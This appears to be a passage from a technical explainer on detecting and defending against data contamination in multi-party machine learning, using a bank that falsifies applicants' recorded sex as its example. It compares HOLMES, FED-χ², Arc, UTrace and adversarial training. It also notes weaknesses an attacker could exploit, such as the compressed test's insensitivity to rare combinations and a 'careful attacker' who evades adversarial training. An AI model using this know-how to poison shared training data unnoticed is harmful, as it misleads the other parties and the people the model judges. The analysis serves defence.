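Chang and colleagues found that 200 totals gave an approximation factor of 1.1. Unlike the usual chi-square statistic, the sum on the left doesn't divide each squared gap by the expected count, so 20 extra records add the same amount to it whether the expected count is four or 400. This makes the compressed test less sensitive to rare combinations, which an attacker can exploit with the fewest records.

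The table compares the time for one compressed test on four attributes with ten values each, when every party has 100,000 records.

| Method | 2 parties | 6 parties | 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | 58 seconds | 4.8 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| One reusable proof per party | 44 minutes | 43 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Secure computation among all parties | 35 minutes | 10 hours | 25 hours |

The time for HOLMES grows in proportion to the number of other parties, so twenty parties would need about 18 minutes.

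A complete set of tests on the marketing records, with two banks and 41,188 records each, took 29 seconds. The compressed test took 22 seconds, and checking that every value lay in its permitted range took another five. The t-test comparing the banks' average call durations took only 0.12 seconds. The same t-test can replace a chi-square test on sex, because the share of women is the average of a value that is 1 for women and 0 for men. At 0.12 seconds each, 585 comparisons would take just over a minute. However, the t-test as written in the paper only detects a higher average in the first dataset, so the parties would have to run it in both directions.

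To measure sensitivity, Chang and colleagues generated 40,000 values, split them in half, and changed randomly chosen values in one half by 1. The chi-square tests detected the change once about 5% of the values had changed, and the t-test at about 10%. A contamination attack should be easier to detect at the same party rate, because it moves all the altered records to one value instead of spreading small changes over many.

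HOLMES proves that the statistics match the loaded data, not that the data are true. The parties also have to decide which tests to run, and every result reveals a little about the data. A dishonest party could find another party's exact average by asking whether it is 0.01, then 0.02 and so on. Chang and colleagues suggest fixing a list of permitted tests or limiting how many can be run.

### FED-χ²: links in the pooled data

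*FED-χ²* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) also uses secure aggregation, but for a different kind of chi-square test, which checks whether two variables are linked in all the parties' data combined. The server first obtains the pooled totals for each variable. Each party then uses a random projection to compress its own table into a short list of numbers, and the server estimates the chi-square statistic from the sum of these lists.

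With lists of 50 numbers, the estimate was off by about 20%, which is accurate enough to find a strong false link. When one bank records 300 rejected men as women, the statistic for the pooled table of sex and decision rises from zero to 177. But a real link between sex and rejection would also give a high value, and no one can tell from the sum which bank caused it. Wang and colleagues also assume that every participant is honest and explicitly leave out data poisoning, so a malicious bank could send a false list.

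Their method protects the pooled table only if the table has many cells, and they recommend about 20 values per variable. If the table has only two sexes and two decisions, the server could work out the pooled counts, though not any single bank's.

### Arc: audits of committed data

If a problem appears months after training, an investigator needs to know that the data the parties hand over is the data they used in training. Arc, a system from Lycklama and colleagues, has each party commit to its data before training. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes the data without revealing it. Arc checks the commitment with a random evaluation like the one in HOLMES, but the commitment stays the same size however large the dataset is.

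Anyone who receives a prediction also gets a 720-byte receipt that ties it to the model and to every party's committed data. To request an audit, that person submits the receipt, and the parties supply their data again under secure computation. If a party supplies different data or quits the audit, the protocol identifies that party. This suits a dispute over a mortgage application, because the applicant can prove that the complaint concerns a real prediction.

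Arc adds little to training time. On ADULT, it added five seconds to a run that took two minutes and 2.2 minutes to one that took 2.1 days. To find the responsible party, Arc uses the same kind of approximate unlearning as Camel. Lycklama and colleagues describe this audit but did not time it. The four audits they timed concern robustness, fairness, the influence of individual records and the influence of individual attributes.

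### How often a flag is wrong

Let $\pi$ be the share of parties that contaminate their data, $t$ the probability that a check flags a contaminating party and $f$ the probability that it flags an honest one. The probability that a flagged party is guilty is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one bank in 100 poisons its data, and a check catches 80% of those banks but also flags 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 banks, it flags eight of the ten that poison their data and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so only 14% of the flagged banks are guilty. If the check flagged 0.1% of honest banks instead, 89% of the flagged banks would be guilty. Nobody knows the true share of banks that poison their data. If it were one in 1,000, less than 2% of the banks flagged by the original check would be guilty.

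In *UTrace*'s tests with a single BadNets attacker, UTrace and unlearning both nearly always found the attacker, but unlearning raised more false alarms, even with nearly uniform honest data. At those rates, if one owner in 100 were malicious, 98% of UTrace's flags would be correct, compared with 29% of unlearning's.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two checks had the same error rates and their mistakes were independent, 72% of the banks flagged by both would be guilty. But an honest bank with unusual customers may fail a chi-square test and a leave-one-party-out check for the same reason. If the second check flagged half of the honest banks that had failed the first, only 21% of the banks flagged twice would be guilty.

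### Which checks to run first

Before training, the coordinating party can have every party commit to its data. It can then compare each party's data with the rest, testing each attribute both alone and together with the label. The comparison takes one pass over the records, and basing the thresholds on the normal variation between honest parties limits false alarms.

After training, the coordinating party can compute precision for each label and attribute group on independent validation records, and run the local models on other parties' data. If these results point to one bank, it can train a model without that bank and see whether precision recovers. For comparison, it should also train a second model that leaves out an honest-looking bank of similar size instead. Two extra training runs take much less compute than ten or twenty. Once the model is in use, influence scores can help trace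 individual complaints.

HOLMES stops the training if any party rejects a test result. In most consortia, a milder response to a first flag would make more sense, preferably one the parties agree on before anyone sees the results.

### Inquiry, reduced weight or exclusion

An auditor needs to inspect only a few records if the check has identified the attribute and label. After the malicious bank alters 100 records, its data contain 130 rejected women, 90 of whom are really men. An auditor who compares five of these 130 records with the original applications has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one falsified record. With five records drawn from all 2,000, the chance is only about 21%. Even if the bank altered just 20 records, checking five of its rejected women would expose the attack 86% of the time. The auditor needs access to genuine originals, so this method works less well for data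 that exist only in the bank's own systems.

If the originals match, the bank may simply have different customers or harsher rules. The other parties may still not want the joint model to learn those rules, but they have no grounds to accuse the bank of falsifying data.

During an inquiry, the coordinating party can reduce the bank's weight in training. This does limited harm to an honest bank but only partly repairs the model. If the bank recorded 300 rejected men as women, halving its weight lowers the rejection rate among women from 30.4% to 25.9%, still well above the original 20%.

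Removing the contaminated attribute from the model's inputs can work better. Those 300 records have true labels, so without the sex column they become ordinary rejected applications and the false link disappears. The parties also don't have to decide who was at fault. Removing the attribute doesn't correct falsified labels, though, and it is a poor option for a medical model that needs a patient's sex as an input.

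Excluding the bank removes its unaltered records along with its altered ones. If the flag was wrong, the joint model loses data on the customers its training data covers least. Exclusion therefore calls for stronger evidence than an unusual distribution, such as falsified original records.

### Adversarial training

Hayes and Ohrimenko preferred a defence that does not require identifying the attacker. They train a second model, $g$, to predict which party a record came from, using only the output of the main model, $f$. At the same time, they train $f$ to predict the right label and to make $g$ less accurate. If $f$ learns the false link, it gives the contaminated label more often on the attacker's records, which helps $g$ trace those records to the attacker. The main model can avoid this by not learning the link.

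Let $L_f$ be the average log-probability that $f$ gives to the true label, and $L_g$ the average log-probability that $g$ gives to the true party. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta_f}\,\max_{\theta_g}\; c\,L_g - L_f$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\theta_g$ are the two models' parameters. The constant $c$, which Hayes and Ohrimenko set to 3, determines how much hiding the party matters compared with predicting the label. The method needs one training run, but with two models of similar size.

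Adversarial training substantially reduced contamination accuracy with one malicious party and joint rates of 10% on ADULT and CREDIT CARD and 5% on NEWS20. The model also had higher validation accuracy than the ordinary joint model or a local one. On ADULT, contamination accuracy stayed close to the local model's at every joint rate tested. A variant that trained $f$ to make all parties look equally likely still reduced contamination when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties.

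On unaltered ADULT records divided among nine parties by occupation, adversarial training lowered average accuracy only from 0.715 to 0.709. A newly trained model could then identify the party from the output 19.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% without the defence and 11.1% by random guessing. Some parties may have lost more accuracy than the average. If the whole loss fell on one of the nine, that party's accuracy would drop by more than five points. The experiment also had no attacker, so we cannot tell from it whether the defence can remove a false link when the parties' data differ.

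The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Let $Q$ be the party that supplied a record, $F$ the output of the main model and $Z$ the contaminated data. The entropy $H(A \mid B)$ measures how uncertain $A$ remains once $B$ is known. The theorem is that $F$ is independent of $Z$ if $H(Z \mid Q) = 0$, meaning that the party's identity completely determines the contamination, and $H(Q \mid F) = H(Q)$, meaning that the output reveals nothing about the party.

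If $Z$ describes individual records, the first condition fails for any party that alters only some of its data. At a party rate of 50%, a record known to come from the attacker has only a 50% chance of being altered. If $Z$ describes only which parties are contaminated, the condition holds, but the theorem then guarantees only that the output doesn't reveal whether a record came from a contaminated party, so the model could still treat women unfairly at every bank.

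One example is the careful attacker, which swaps applicants' recorded sex without changing the share of women among them. If sex is the model's only input, its outputs have the same distribution at every bank, whatever it has learned. The second model therefore cannot identify the attacker, and adversarial training has no effect. With more attributes, the altered records might reveal the attacker, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

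The defence can also erase genuine local patterns. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 30% at another hospital of the same size. A perfect diagnostic model would give positive results at these two rates, which would help $g$ tell the hospitals apart. To make the rates equal, the model would have to misdiagnose at least 10% of all patients. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that a model may be unable to both predict perfectly and hide the party, which is why they weight the two goals with $c$. A disease that occurs at only one hospital poses a similar problem, because its link to local symptoms can look just like an attacker's false link.

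This defence seems to have no independent evaluations from 2025 or 2026. The most useful evaluation would test it with parties whose honest data differ and an attacker that alters only a few percent of its records.
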